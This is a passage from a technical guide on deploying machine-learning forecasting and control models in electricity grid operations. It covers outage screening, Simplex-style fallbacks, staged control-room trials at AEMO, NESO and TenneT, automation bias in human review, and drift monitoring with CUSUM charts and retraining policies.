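Manoharan simulated three public test networks, with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes, under more stressful conditions than those in the calibration data. A fixed threshold based on past data worked on the 300-node network. On the other two, between 50% and 86% of the outages it skipped would have caused overloads. Adaptive conformal inference did not solve the problem. In stressed conditions on the largest network, 97% of the dangerous outages had scores that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from safe ones.

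The table compares methods on the largest network under shift:

| Method | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Outages needing a full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set on past data | 67.1% | Under 1% |
| Full calculation for the highest scores only | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited selective verification | 1.1% | 47% |

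The last two methods used the same amount of computing. The audited method probably did better because it could check more outages in stressed conditions and fewer in calm ones.

In another test, Manoharan switched the 300-node network to a cheaper way of operating that ignored N-1 security, which raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. A threshold calibrated before the switch let through 16.6%, slightly over the budget, while the audited method let through 4.3%.

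For a single operating point, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. Pooling outages from several operating points raised the range to 36% to 80% but made results less frequent. In the test with the cheaper operating method, the saving fell to about 16%. The paper gives two figures for the share of full calculations on the largest network, 23% in one table and 47% in two others. Only 47% fits its stated range of savings.

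The method saved little time on the 300-node network, cutting screening from about three seconds when all 268 outages were checked to 0.8 seconds. An operator that screens every five minutes could check every outage. The method would be more useful on much larger networks, for pairs of failures, or for a controller that must compare many possible actions.

The guarantee is also much weaker than N-1 security. On the largest network, 1.1% of the skipped outages amounts to about ten dangerous ones that nobody would see. Operators can reduce this risk by always checking the outages with the worst consequences and by repeating the audit. If each audit covers a fifth of the outages, one that stays dangerous has an 89% chance of being checked at least once in ten successive audits.

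The method covers only overloaded lines, not voltage problems. It also relies on the power-flow program and its data, so an incorrect line status would make the audit wrong as well. Manoharan has not yet tested it with a trained machine-learning controller or on a working grid.

### Handing over and switching back

Control engineers have a standard design for handovers between controllers, called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler, verified backup, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system.

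The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states in which this is possible recoverable and describes a common way to add a margin. Suppose a line is rated at 500 MW, its flow can rise by 10 MW a second, and the backup needs five seconds to stop the rise. The line is then in a recoverable state up to 450 MW. If the monitor checks every two seconds, the flow can rise another 20 MW between checks, so the monitor should switch at 430 MW.

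In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues automatically derived the conditions for switching a small grid from a neural controller to a backup. In a real-time simulator, the design kept the grid safe even when they attacked the neural network. It depends on a mathematical proof that the backup is safe, which would probably be much harder to obtain for a large transmission grid.

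For a day-ahead forecast, the margin is the time staff need to switch to the regression forecast before the decision is due. If they need 30 minutes to prepare that forecast and adjust the reserve, a handover at 11:45 is too late for the noon decision. The operator can avoid this by running the regression every morning, even when it doesn't expect to need it.

Switching back from the backup controller to the neural network needs its own rule. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Phan and colleagues added a way to return control to the network and retrain it after a failure. They tested it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, so the results are only indirect evidence for power systems.

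The example operator could let the duty forecaster restore the model once someone has found the cause of the handover and all checks have passed for two days. The temperature for switching back to the model should also be higher than the one for switching away from it. If forecasts for successive days are −8.8, −9.1, −8.9 and −9.2°C, a single limit of −9°C causes three changes in four days. If the model returns only when the forecast is above −7°C, there is only one change. Each change alters the reserve and may mean starting or stopping a plant, so frequent changes cost money and give staff more chances to make mistakes.

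### False alarms and missed errors

Each extra check finds some errors and raises some false alarms. In the example, the comparison with the regression raises about 17 false alarms a year. If the other five checks each raise one on 1% of days, there would be false alarms on about 34 days a year in total. If the model is badly wrong on five days a year and the checks catch four of them, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

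If every alarm led to a day on the fallback, the operator would run on the fallback for 38 days to avoid four bad forecasts. This is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 9.5 times as much as a day on the fallback. If extra reserve costs $100,000 a day, for example, a missed error would have to cost at least $950,000. A blackout can easily cost more than that, but most bad forecasts don't cause one.

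A review by the forecaster is less disruptive than a handover, so it suits the less reliable checks. It still takes attention, and CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The agency advises companies to compare the number of false alarms a system raises with the number of correct ones.

The operator can first decide how many false alarms it will accept, then set the limits to miss as few errors as possible, as Oelhaf and colleagues did with their fault detectors. Raising the limit on the gap between the two forecasts from 1,000 to 1,500 MW would reduce this comparison's false alarms from 17 a year to about one. In the example, this loses little protection in cold snaps, because the comparison misses errors during cold snaps at either limit.

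### When the fallback fails

A fallback is likely to fail at the same time as the model if the same fault can disable both. Suppose the regression is unavailable on 2% of days and the operator needs it on 20 days a year. If the causes are unrelated, both methods will be unavailable about once in two and a half years. But if a failed weather feed causes the handover on five of those 20 days and the regression uses the same feed, both will be unavailable five times a year.

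The 2003 blackout included a failure of this kind. When the main server running FirstEnergy's alarm program failed, a backup server took over the program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

The fallback also has to work in the hardest conditions, and a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that it will. Staff should test it on past cold snaps and outages. They should also check its output each morning the same way they check the model's, since a regression can receive bad data too.

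Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. One way is to keep the most recent plan that passed a safety check and return to it if both the main controller and the fallback produce something unsafe. The paper's examples are groups of robots and aircraft. A grid operator could similarly keep its last checked set of plant commitments, but that plan goes out of date as load and weather change, so it can only be a stopgap.

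The example operator therefore needs a third method that uses neither the model nor the regression. A forecaster could start from the load on a similar past day, adjust it by hand and hold extra reserve. CISA recommends adding ways to bypass or replace an AI system to existing safety and incident procedures. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so the operator has to test in trials and drills whether its staff are ready to take over.

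The checking software can also fail. If it raises an alarm only when it finds a problem, operators can mistake a crash for a day without problems, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. It is safer for the software to issue a dated confirmation each morning that every check has run and passed. If no confirmation arrives by 10:15, the commitment software uses the regression's forecast instead of the model's.

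## Trial operation and the operator's part

Unlike offline tests, a trial in the control room can show whether live data arrives on time every morning and how forecasters behave once they see the model's usually accurate predictions on their screens. The operator should gradually increase the model's influence over decisions, and decide beforehand what would stop the trial.

### Stages of a first release

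In shadow running, the model works on live data but its output doesn't affect operations. After that, a few forecasters see the output, then all shifts use it as advice, and finally, if the operator allows it at all, the model acts alone within narrow limits. The example operator could use these rules:

| Stage | Entry conditions | Evidence to collect | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The model has passed its offline tests, and its output cannot reach the commitment software | Late forecasts, errors beside the regression's, alarms from the checking software | Two missed deadlines in a month, or larger average errors than the regression's after eight weeks |
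| Display to a few forecasters | Shadow results are within the error limits, and these forecasters have had training | Each forecaster's own forecast before and after seeing the model's | Forecasts get worse after people see the model's, or someone uses it for another decision |
| Advisory use | Every shift has practised switching to the fallback | Every change to the model's output, with the reason | A shortfall above 1,000 MW inside the operating envelope that no check flagged |
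| Limited automatic action | A year of advisory use, including a winter, and a limit that conventional software enforces | Each action, and whether it turned out to be needed | Any action beyond the limit, or a failed attempt to switch the model off |

Eight weeks is long enough to compare average errors. On ordinary days, the example network's average error is about 180 MW smaller than the regression's. If the standard deviations and correlation given earlier hold, the daily difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 375 MW, so the average difference over 56 days has a standard error of about 50 MW, less than a third of the network's advantage.

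Shadow running, like a replay, is a weaker test for a model that recommends actions, because nobody sees what an unused recommendation would have done. To estimate its effect, staff have to save the state of the grid when the model makes the recommendation and simulate the action afterwards.

In the display stage, forecasters should write down their own forecast before they look at the model's. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they agreed with the model or copied it. The same doubt applies to the last stage. If staff accepted 98% of the model's proposals to add reserve, the proposals may have been good or the staff may have stopped checking. The decision to allow automatic action should therefore be based on how often the grid needed the extra reserve.

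### A live entry test in Australia

Owners of wind and solar farms can send the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) their own forecasts of output five minutes ahead, and the dispatch software can use them instead of AEMO's. AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out the rules for admitting these forecasts to live dispatch. The rules cover any forecasting method, whether or not it uses machine learning.

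AEMO receives the forecasts in its live system but keeps them out of dispatch for at least eight full weeks. To pass, a forecast must meet three conditions:

- It arrived at least 10 seconds before the start of the interval in 95% of five-minute intervals.
- AEMO could assess it in at least 60% of intervals. This excludes intervals when dispatch held the farm below its available output, unless the farm supplied a good measurement of what it could have produced.
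- Its average error and its root-mean-square error were both no larger than those of AEMO's forecast.

The root-mean-square condition keeps out a forecast that is slightly better on most days but occasionally misses badly.

If a forecast fails, AEMO tests it again each week, on a window that grows to 16 weeks, which makes the test easier to pass. If results in different weeks are independent, a forecast exactly as accurate as AEMO's has a 50% chance of passing on a single measure after eight weeks, but about a 70% chance of passing at some point by week 16. This suits AEMO, which wants reasonable assurance that the new forecast is not materially worse. An operator that wants proof of an improvement should fix the length of its trial in advance.

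After admission, the weekly tests continue, and AEMO removes a forecast that is no longer good enough. Its control room can also remove one immediately for gross errors, and dispatch then returns to AEMO's own forecast.

AEMO required 80% until January 2022, and reported that lowering the condition to 60% had reduced delays in accreditation (AEMO, 2022). But owners may withhold their forecasts for any interval, and AEMO encourages them to do so when they expect a forecast to be inaccurate. If too few intervals remain, AEMO cannot test the forecast, which keeps its current status even if it is performing poorly. WattClarity, which analyses the Australian market, described a forecasting system that had only 53% of its intervals available for assessment in one week, though it saw no sign that the owner was trying to avoid the test. An operator running its own trial can avoid this problem by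 recording every output, including those that the model or its owner withheld.

The comparison also depends on the baseline forecast. AEMO replaced its own forecasting system in November 2022, and according to WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, AEMO temporarily paused removals so that participants could adapt.

By March 2025, 39 of 82 wind units were self-forecasting, and dispatch used self-forecasts in 40% of intervals across all wind units, according to WattClarity's *Adoption and use of dispatch self-forecasting for wind units, Q1 2025* (2025). These forecasts went directly from shadow running to automatic use because they arrive 10 seconds before the dispatch software needs them, which is too late for anyone to review them.

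### Trials in British and Dutch control rooms

In May 2021, Britain's system operator, now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), began a project to set reserves with machine learning. Its existing method recalculated reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. The new model uses boosted decision trees, with inputs such as wind forecasts and the previous day's demand. For each half-hour, it estimates the reserve that would be enough 99.7% of the time.

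NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that preparing the data took two thirds of the project's time, so the planned dashboard was not ready at the end of the first phase. NESO then planned to run the model in shadow mode so that staff could explore and comment on its recommendations. The tool would run beside the existing one for up to a year before daily use, according to NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*.

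The project team had difficulty getting comments from the control room because its engineers worked shifts, while the team worked office hours, and people on shift were often too busy for meetings. NESO reports that the solution was a control engineer on secondment to an office team, who still worked one shift a week and could pass questions and answers between the two groups. Engineers also disagreed about how the dashboard should present the data, so the team let them customise it.

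NESO's published results come from tests on past data rather than the parallel run. The completion report says the model recommended a similar volume of reserve to the old method but distributed it better. NESO's later account, however, gives an average reduction of 300 MW per half-hour. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024), an evaluation by the Smith Institute, which built the model, gives separate figures for each version. The version that runs at 11 a.m. the day before would have cut reserve by 541 MW, but the reserve would have been too small in 1.1% of half-hours (about 190 a year), against a target of 0.3% (about 50 a year). Meeting the target would have required more reserve, so part of the reduction came from taking more risk than NESO had chosen. The version that runs six hours ahead would have cut reserve by 266 MW and fallen short in 0.6% of half-hours.

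NESO's solar forecasting project reached live use. Engineers saw the first prototype in June 2022 and helped the developers revise it before its release to the control room. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) gives an average error of 650 MW for the operator's earlier national forecast, 233 MW for the project's first models and 190 MW for a later one. All these figures are for 2021, and the developers ran thousands of experiments, so repeated testing on the same year may have made the later results look better than they should. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports an improvement of just over 40% in a broader comparison of forecasts up to eight hours ahead. It also reports availability above 99.5%, which still allows up to 44 hours a year without a forecast.

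Open Climate Fix, the non-profit developer, says the tool saves £30 million a year by reducing reserves, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). Better solar forecasts do not always reduce reserves. When Kalair replaced NESO's solar forecasts with the developer's single-value forecasts, none of the three models for upward reserve clearly improved. Adding the developer's estimates of uncertainty reduced reserves in two of them, with a small increase in risk. A trial should therefore assess the decisions made using the forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

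In the Netherlands, the grid operator TenneT gave its staff a tool, GridOptions, that suggests how to reconfigure substations the evening before an expected overload. The tool uses optimisation rather than a learned model, but the trial raised the same questions about how people work with such tools. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that simple switching plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The full search could produce 20 to 30 new plans a day, and operators had to understand each one before using it. TenneT therefore deployed a fixed shortlist, which its staff would update about once a month after evaluating new plans with the operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes the tool as one that leaves operators in full control.

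### What a trial will probably miss

If an event happens on average once every *T* years, the chance of seeing it at least once in a trial of *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). A one-year trial has about an 18% chance of including an event that happens once every five years, and the trial would have to last 15 years to raise that chance to 95%. An eight-week trial has about a 3% chance if the event can happen at any time of year, and no chance if the event is a cold snap and the trial is in summer.

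A one-year trial will probably still include some unusual event. If ten unrelated kinds of event each occur once in five years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 86%, but the operator cannot choose which. A trial can also miss something as simple as a leap year. Parts of NESO's solar forecasting code failed in one, and three in four one-year trials would not have revealed the fault.

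Simulated events have to fill the gap. In a simulator, staff can face a cold snap outside the range of the model's training data, a temperature feed stuck at a mild value or a forecast that never arrives. The instructor should introduce these without warning during ordinary sessions. Staff will probably still catch more errors in a simulator than on a quiet shift, because they expect trouble there.

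The number of sessions also limits the conclusion. If forecasters catch the planted error in each of 20 independent sessions, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is still about 14%, so the result is good evidence that staff can find the error, but not that they nearly always will.

### Automation bias and routine approval

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a machine fails to report, or to follow its advice even when other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured the effect with students in a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

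Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones. The percentages should not be applied to a control room, because an unusually large share of the suggestions were wrong and reading scans is not much like forecasting load. The direction of the effect probably carries over.

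Of these experiments, the closest to energy work used a simulated process plant. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, recorded how much information 24 participants looked at before acting on a computer's fault diagnosis. Participants generally checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more, but the training did not eliminate the problem. This directly supports planting errors in simulator sessions. Much less evidence comes from working grid control rooms, where staff have years of experience and face real consequences.

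People can also lose situational awareness, which is an up-to-date understanding of the system they supervise. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. People with lower awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to the change from working on the problem to watching the automation's answer. A forecaster who no longer compares weather maps and similar days may be slow to build a forecast by hand when the model fails.

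Forecasters can also start approving forecasts routinely without ever deciding to stop checking them. The example model is badly wrong on about five days a year. If five forecasters share the work equally, each sees about one bad forecast a year and some 70 good ones. Checking a good forecast takes effort and finds nothing, so spending less time on checks seems reasonable.

Managers can look for signs that staff are approving forecasts without checking them by tracking how long staff take to approve a forecast after opening it and what share of forecasts they change. Neither measure is conclusive, since a better model's forecasts need fewer changes. But if approval times fall to a few seconds, staff are not comparing the forecasts with anything.

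### Whether forecasters' changes help

Human review is worth more if people improve the forecasts they change. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff improved one day's forecast and misjudged the next, but two days are too few to show whether staff changes usually help.

The best-known large study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, comes from another industry. It examined more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large changes tended to help, small ones often made forecasts worse, and increases were less likely to help than reductions. Size may matter because people make large changes when they have information the model lacks, such as a planned promotion, and small ones out of habit.

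A grid forecaster often knows about things the model's inputs omit, such as a factory closure or a school holiday. Increases to the model's forecast need more care, because a forecaster who adds 200 MW as insurance may be duplicating the reserve.

An operator can measure the value of staff changes to the model's forecast by saving the original forecast, the final forecast and the reason for each change, then comparing the two forecasts on the same days. Comparing changed days with unchanged ones is misleading, because staff intervene most on difficult days. Small samples mislead too. If staff improved the forecast on 55 of 100 changed days, the result would be within the range expected from chance, because it is only one standard error (five days) above the 50 expected from coin tosses.

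The average size of the improvement matters more than the number of forecasts improved. A forecaster who makes 20 forecasts 50 MW worse and one forecast 1,500 MW better has reduced the total error by 500 MW, and may have prevented an emergency. The operator could discourage changes below, say, 200 MW unless the forecaster can name a reason, and leave larger changes to the forecaster's judgement.

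### Displays, explanations and training

NERC's 2024 white paper recommends that companies agree on how to divide work between the operator and the system, display the model's confidence, give operators a way to report errors, train them in simulators, and have them practice without the tool.

The division of work between the forecaster and the software needs to be more specific than "the forecaster reviews the output". In the example, software already checks the feeds and the operating envelope, so the forecaster can concentrate on events that the inputs don't include. CISA recommends written procedures for AI-related operations and interventions, so that people know their roles before something goes wrong.

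The display could show the 90% interval beside the forecast. It could also show a warning when few past days resemble tomorrow, because the interval may then be too narrow.

NESO's completion report says control engineers could not work with "black box" outputs, so the reserve model came with SHAP values, which split each recommendation into a baseline and the amount each input added or subtracted. For example, a recommendation of 1,400 MW might be a 1,000 MW baseline, plus 500 MW for uncertain wind, minus 100 MW for low demand. Engineers responded very positively.

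Their response shows that they liked the explanations, but not whether the explanations helped them find errors. SHAP values describe how the model reached its number, so if a wind reading were stuck, they would clearly explain a wrong recommendation. Kalair also warns that correlated inputs make it impossible to isolate the exact influence of any one of them. An operator can test whether the explanations help by planting the same errors in simulator sessions with and without them.

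**Error reports.** Staff should be able to report a model error in seconds, and the system should automatically save the inputs, output and model version. Someone also has to tell staff what happened to their reports, or they will stop sending them.

**Training and practice.** PNNL, a US national laboratory, trains operators in a simulated control room, studies how they work there, and offers credit towards NERC certification to encourage utilities to take part. Operators can also get practice without the tool on real shifts. If the example operator used the regression alone for one day a month, the chance of load exceeding the forecast by more than the 1,000 MW reserve would rise from about 0.6% to 5.5% on those days. It is safer for forecasters to prepare their own forecast before opening the model's, which takes time but requires no extra reserve.

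Viebahn and colleagues warn that a collection of separate screens and tools can overload operators and reduce their awareness of the system. A team that adds a display for each new model could therefore weaken the human check it was trying to support.

### Review under time pressure

Critics say human review is often a formality. A person who has two minutes, a dozen other tasks and little information beyond what the model provides will approve almost anything, and the company will still record that a human made the decision. The critics are right about fast decisions. Australia's 39 self-forecasting wind units could together send more than 11,000 forecasts a day, and no control room could examine each one.

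One option is to schedule human review for a time when people can do it properly. TenneT's operators evaluate switching plans before they enter the shortlist, so they already understand the plans they later choose from. AEMO reviews the track record of each forecasting source and leaves individual forecasts to software. With these arrangements, nobody has to find an error in seconds, but both depend on past cases being a fair guide to the next one.

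A rushed reviewer can still catch gross errors, such as a forecast of half the normal load, but conventional software catches them faster and without fatigue. It makes more sense to reserve human attention for cases that software cannot assess.

The example forecaster has two hours, so the objection here is more about habit than time. The operator can measure how long forecasters need to find a planted error in the simulator. If they typically need 15 minutes, a two-hour review is a real safeguard. A safety analysis should give no credit for a review shorter than the time people need, such as a five-minute review in this case. Even for a good review, it should assume no more than DNV's tenfold reduction in risk.

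Incentives can reduce a review to a formality even when there is plenty of time. A forecaster who overrides a correct model has to explain the cost of an unnecessary plant, but can blame the model after approving a wrong forecast. Managers should ask for reasons in both cases, and should not penalise an override that was sensible given the information available at noon.

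## Monitoring, retraining and redeployment

The morning checks will miss a model whose forecasts are 300 MW too low on most days, because an error of that size is ordinary on any single day. A persistent error like this can develop after a successful trial as customers, equipment and weather change. Engineers call this gradual form of distribution shift "drift". Staff have to detect it, then decide whether to retrain the model and whether the new version is safe to use.

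### What to watch

The example operator could review five kinds of record:

| Record | When staff have it | What would prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A weather station averages more than 1°C away from the others over a month |
| Outputs | At once | The average gap between the model's forecast and the regression's exceeds 200 MW over a month |
| Errors | The next day | An alarm on the chart described below |
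| Coverage | The next day, but it takes months to judge | A 90% interval misses more than 15 times in 100 days |
| Overrides | The same day | The share of forecasts that staff change doubles, or falls almost to zero |

Monthly averages reveal errors too small for the morning checks to catch, such as a station that reads 3°C too warm. If an accurate station's daily average typically differs from the others by a random 1.5°C, its 30-day average typically differs by only about 0.3°C, so a lasting error of 3°C is obvious.

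Coverage takes longer to judge. Even if the interval is correct, chance will produce more than 15 misses in about 4% of 100-day periods. If coverage has fallen to 80%, misses will exceed the limit of 15 in about 87% of those periods.

Overrides can hide drift. If forecasters notice that the model's forecasts are too low and add 300 MW each morning, the final forecast stays accurate while the model gets worse. Staff should therefore calculate errors from the model's original output, and keep running the model on days when the operator uses the fallback.

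*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic papers and less formal sources, such as blogs and white papers. The usual way to monitor performance was to compare predictions with true outcomes, which measures errors directly. Comparing recent inputs with older ones requires no outcomes, but the shifts it finds may not affect performance. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, adds that some failures cause no detectable shift.

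There is much less evidence that monitoring improves operations. Naveed and colleagues found only one paper that monitored business value and user engagement, and most of the sources did not specify an industry. An operator can borrow methods from this research but has to set alarm limits from its own records.

### When the truth comes late or never

Staff can check a load forecast against the actual load within a day, though meter corrections may come later. They can check an N-1 screening model at any time by running a full power flow on a random sample of cases. Maintenance models are harder to monitor, because repairs prevent the failures that would confirm their warnings.

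In the earlier fleet of 100 generators, an average of two would fail each year without repairs, and the model flags 90% of these. If planners repair every flagged generator, about 0.2 failures a year remain. If the model stopped working and flagged the same number of generators (about seven) at random, about 1.9 failures a year would remain. Counting failures would usually reveal the difference, but about 15% of years would pass without a failure even if the model had stopped working.

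Failure counts don't reveal false warnings, because a healthy generator keeps running whether or not anyone repairs it. Technicians can measure false warnings by recording the condition of each part they remove. Where a failure would do little harm, planners can also leave a few randomly chosen components in service after a warning and watch them closely.

Naveed and colleagues describe two ways to monitor a model when actual outcomes are not available. Staff can track the model's confidence in its predictions, or run a second model trained for the same task and look for disagreements. Both are less reliable than checking predictions against outcomes, because a model can be confident in a wrong prediction and two models can make the same error.

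### A CUSUM chart of forecast errors

CISA suggests monitoring a maintenance model with statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to find unusual results. One method, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small errors until their total is unlikely to be due to chance.

Each day, staff divide the forecast error by its usual standard deviation, which is 400 MW in the example:

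*y* = (actual load − forecast)/400

They then update two totals, which both start at zero:

- *H* = max(0, previous *H* + *y* − 0.5)
- *L* = max(0, previous *L* − *y* − 0.5)

*H* grows when load is repeatedly above the forecast, and *L* grows when it is repeatedly below. The 0.5, called the allowance, pulls both totals back towards zero while the model is working well. An alarm sounds when either total exceeds 5. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, engineers usually set the allowance to half the shift they want to detect quickly. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, or 400 MW here.

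Suppose a new data centre adds 400 MW to load, and none of the model's inputs reflect it:

| Day | Load minus forecast | *y* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 MW | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 760 MW | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 80 MW | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 640 MW | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 440 MW | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | −120 MW | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 800 MW | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 520 MW | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 360 MW | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 600 MW | 1.5 | 5.7 (alarm) |

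The alarm comes on day ten, although no single error exceeded the 1,000 MW reserve. To estimate the size of the shift, staff can divide *H* by the number of days since it was last zero, then add the allowance. Here, 5.7/9 + 0.5 is about 1.13 standard deviations, or 450 MW.

The textbook chapter compares this chart with a simpler one that raises an alarm when a single error exceeds three standard deviations:

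| Lasting shift in the error | Average days to a CUSUM alarm | Average days to a single-error alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 200 MW | 38 | 155 |
| 400 MW | 10.4 | 44 |
| 800 MW | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,600 MW | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once every 15 months. Engineers often run both charts because the simpler one reacts faster to large shocks. With both running, the example operator would get a false alarm about every seven months.

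Neither chart reacts fast enough to protect the operator in a storm. In a cold snap with errors of 1,600 MW, *H* reaches 3.5 on the first day and 7 on the second. By the time staff know the second day's peak, they have already committed plants for the third, so the alarm can't affect a commitment until the fourth day, when a five-day cold snap is nearly over. Even the single-error alarm comes too late for the first two peaks.

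Checks that work before an error occurs have to cover this gap. For cold weather, the check is the operating envelope's −9°C limit. If a factory closes or a government orders a lockdown, the forecaster has to adjust the forecast by hand. During the day, dispatchers can compare load with the forecast every hour and start any plants that can still be ready in time. Retraining is usually too slow to help. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* notes that many ways of adapting a model require substantial retraining, expert knowledge or labelled data from the new conditions, which is often impractical when conditions change quickly.

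The alarm times in the table also assume that errors on different days are independent. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* found that this is rarely true. As a rough estimate, a correlation of 0.25 between successive days would cause a false CUSUM alarm every two or three months. Staff can correct for this by running the chart on past errors from a period when the model worked well, then raising the alarm level until false alarms are rare enough.

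### What a drift alarm means

Many drift detectors compare two periods of data, so their results depend on the choice of periods. Suppose load rises steadily by 10 MW a day for 100 days. The averages of the first and second halves differ by 500 MW, but the averages of the first and last ten days differ by 900 MW. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that apparent drift is partly a product of this choice. They also point out that staff can rarely verify an alarm, because real data don't come with a record of when the underlying behaviour changed.

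Researchers tested drift detectors on 11 datasets. On an electricity dataset, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time without a detector and 82.4% with one, while a rule that just repeated the previous label was right 84.8% of the time. The detector may have helped only because each alarm made the classifier retrain on recent data. Across the tests, ordinary models trained on batches of past data often did better than models with detectors. These were classification tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about load forecasting, but they are still a good reason to compare any drift detector with plain scheduled retraining before paying for it.

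An alarm can also have several causes, which need different responses. Leest and colleagues give the example of a sudden drop in a website's younger visitors, which could come from a marketing campaign, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data. An energy company could use these rules:

| What staff find | Response |
|---|---|
| A sensor or data feed has failed | Repair it and keep the bad readings out of training |
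| Demand has changed for a short time | Adjust the forecast by hand or use the fallback, and wait |
| Demand has changed for good | Retrain the model, and hold more reserve until the new version is ready |
| The errors began with a new version, and the old version doesn't make them | Return to the old version |

Staff need to know what else happened at the time to tell these causes apart. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often leave this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes. A shared log of sensor replacements, new large customers, tariff changes and software releases would help staff explain most alarms faster.

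### Scheduled, triggered or continuous retraining

**Scheduled retraining** is the easiest policy to plan because staff know when they must test a new version. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) retrained its models every month on two of its datasets, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training.

More frequent retraining doesn't always help. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of models that predict bid prices in Germany's reserve market. Revenue barely changed, and some models did worse. The test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining could not add much. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) studied models trained on many series at once and concluded that they don't need continuous retraining.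 It cites savings of up to 75% in computing costs from retraining less often.

The schedule can also differ by region. *Open, Reproducible Per-Bidding-Zone Carbon Intensity for Nordic Power Systems* (2026) examined emissions per unit of electricity in nine price zones. In four zones, this figure changed by only a few percent a year, so an annual update was enough. One zone had a lasting trend as gas plants closed, and needed regular updates. In another, the large changes came from an outage at a gas liquefaction plant and its later recovery, so updates could not have been scheduled for them in advance.

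**Triggered retraining** starts when a detector raises an alarm. It avoids unnecessary work in stable periods, but it depends on the detector. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) compared it with scheduled retraining on electricity data from New South Wales and Zurich. Compared with a model that was never updated, scheduled retraining cut the average error by about 65% in New South Wales and 26% in Zurich. Triggered retraining cut it by 52–65% and 9–24%, depending on the settings, so it never did better than the schedule. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reported better results for triggered retraining in forecasts of computing capacity, where it took less time than monthly retraining and was about as accurate on most series. The paper still recommends a schedule for some series.

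**Continuous updating** adjusts the model after every result. It adapts fastest, but the model can learn from a stuck meter's readings, or from a drop in demand caused by a request that wasn't marked in the data, before anyone notices. It also creates a new, untested version every day. An operator that uses it should limit how much the model can change in a day, save a copy each night and run a fixed version alongside for comparison.

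A reasonable policy for a load forecast is to retrain the model on a schedule, and also when staff have confirmed a lasting change. In the weeks between retrainings, staff can apply a small continuous correction to the forecast.

### Adaptive forecasting during the lockdowns and since

The lockdowns of 2020 were a severe test of continuous updating. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, by researchers at EDF, tests several ways of adapting a model between March and June 2020. The model had been trained on French load from 2012 to August 2019.

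One was a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time. The researchers kept the model's fitted curves for temperature, time of year and so on, but multiplied each curve by a factor that could change. After each result, the filter updated the factors:

new factors = old factors + *K* × (actual load − forecast)

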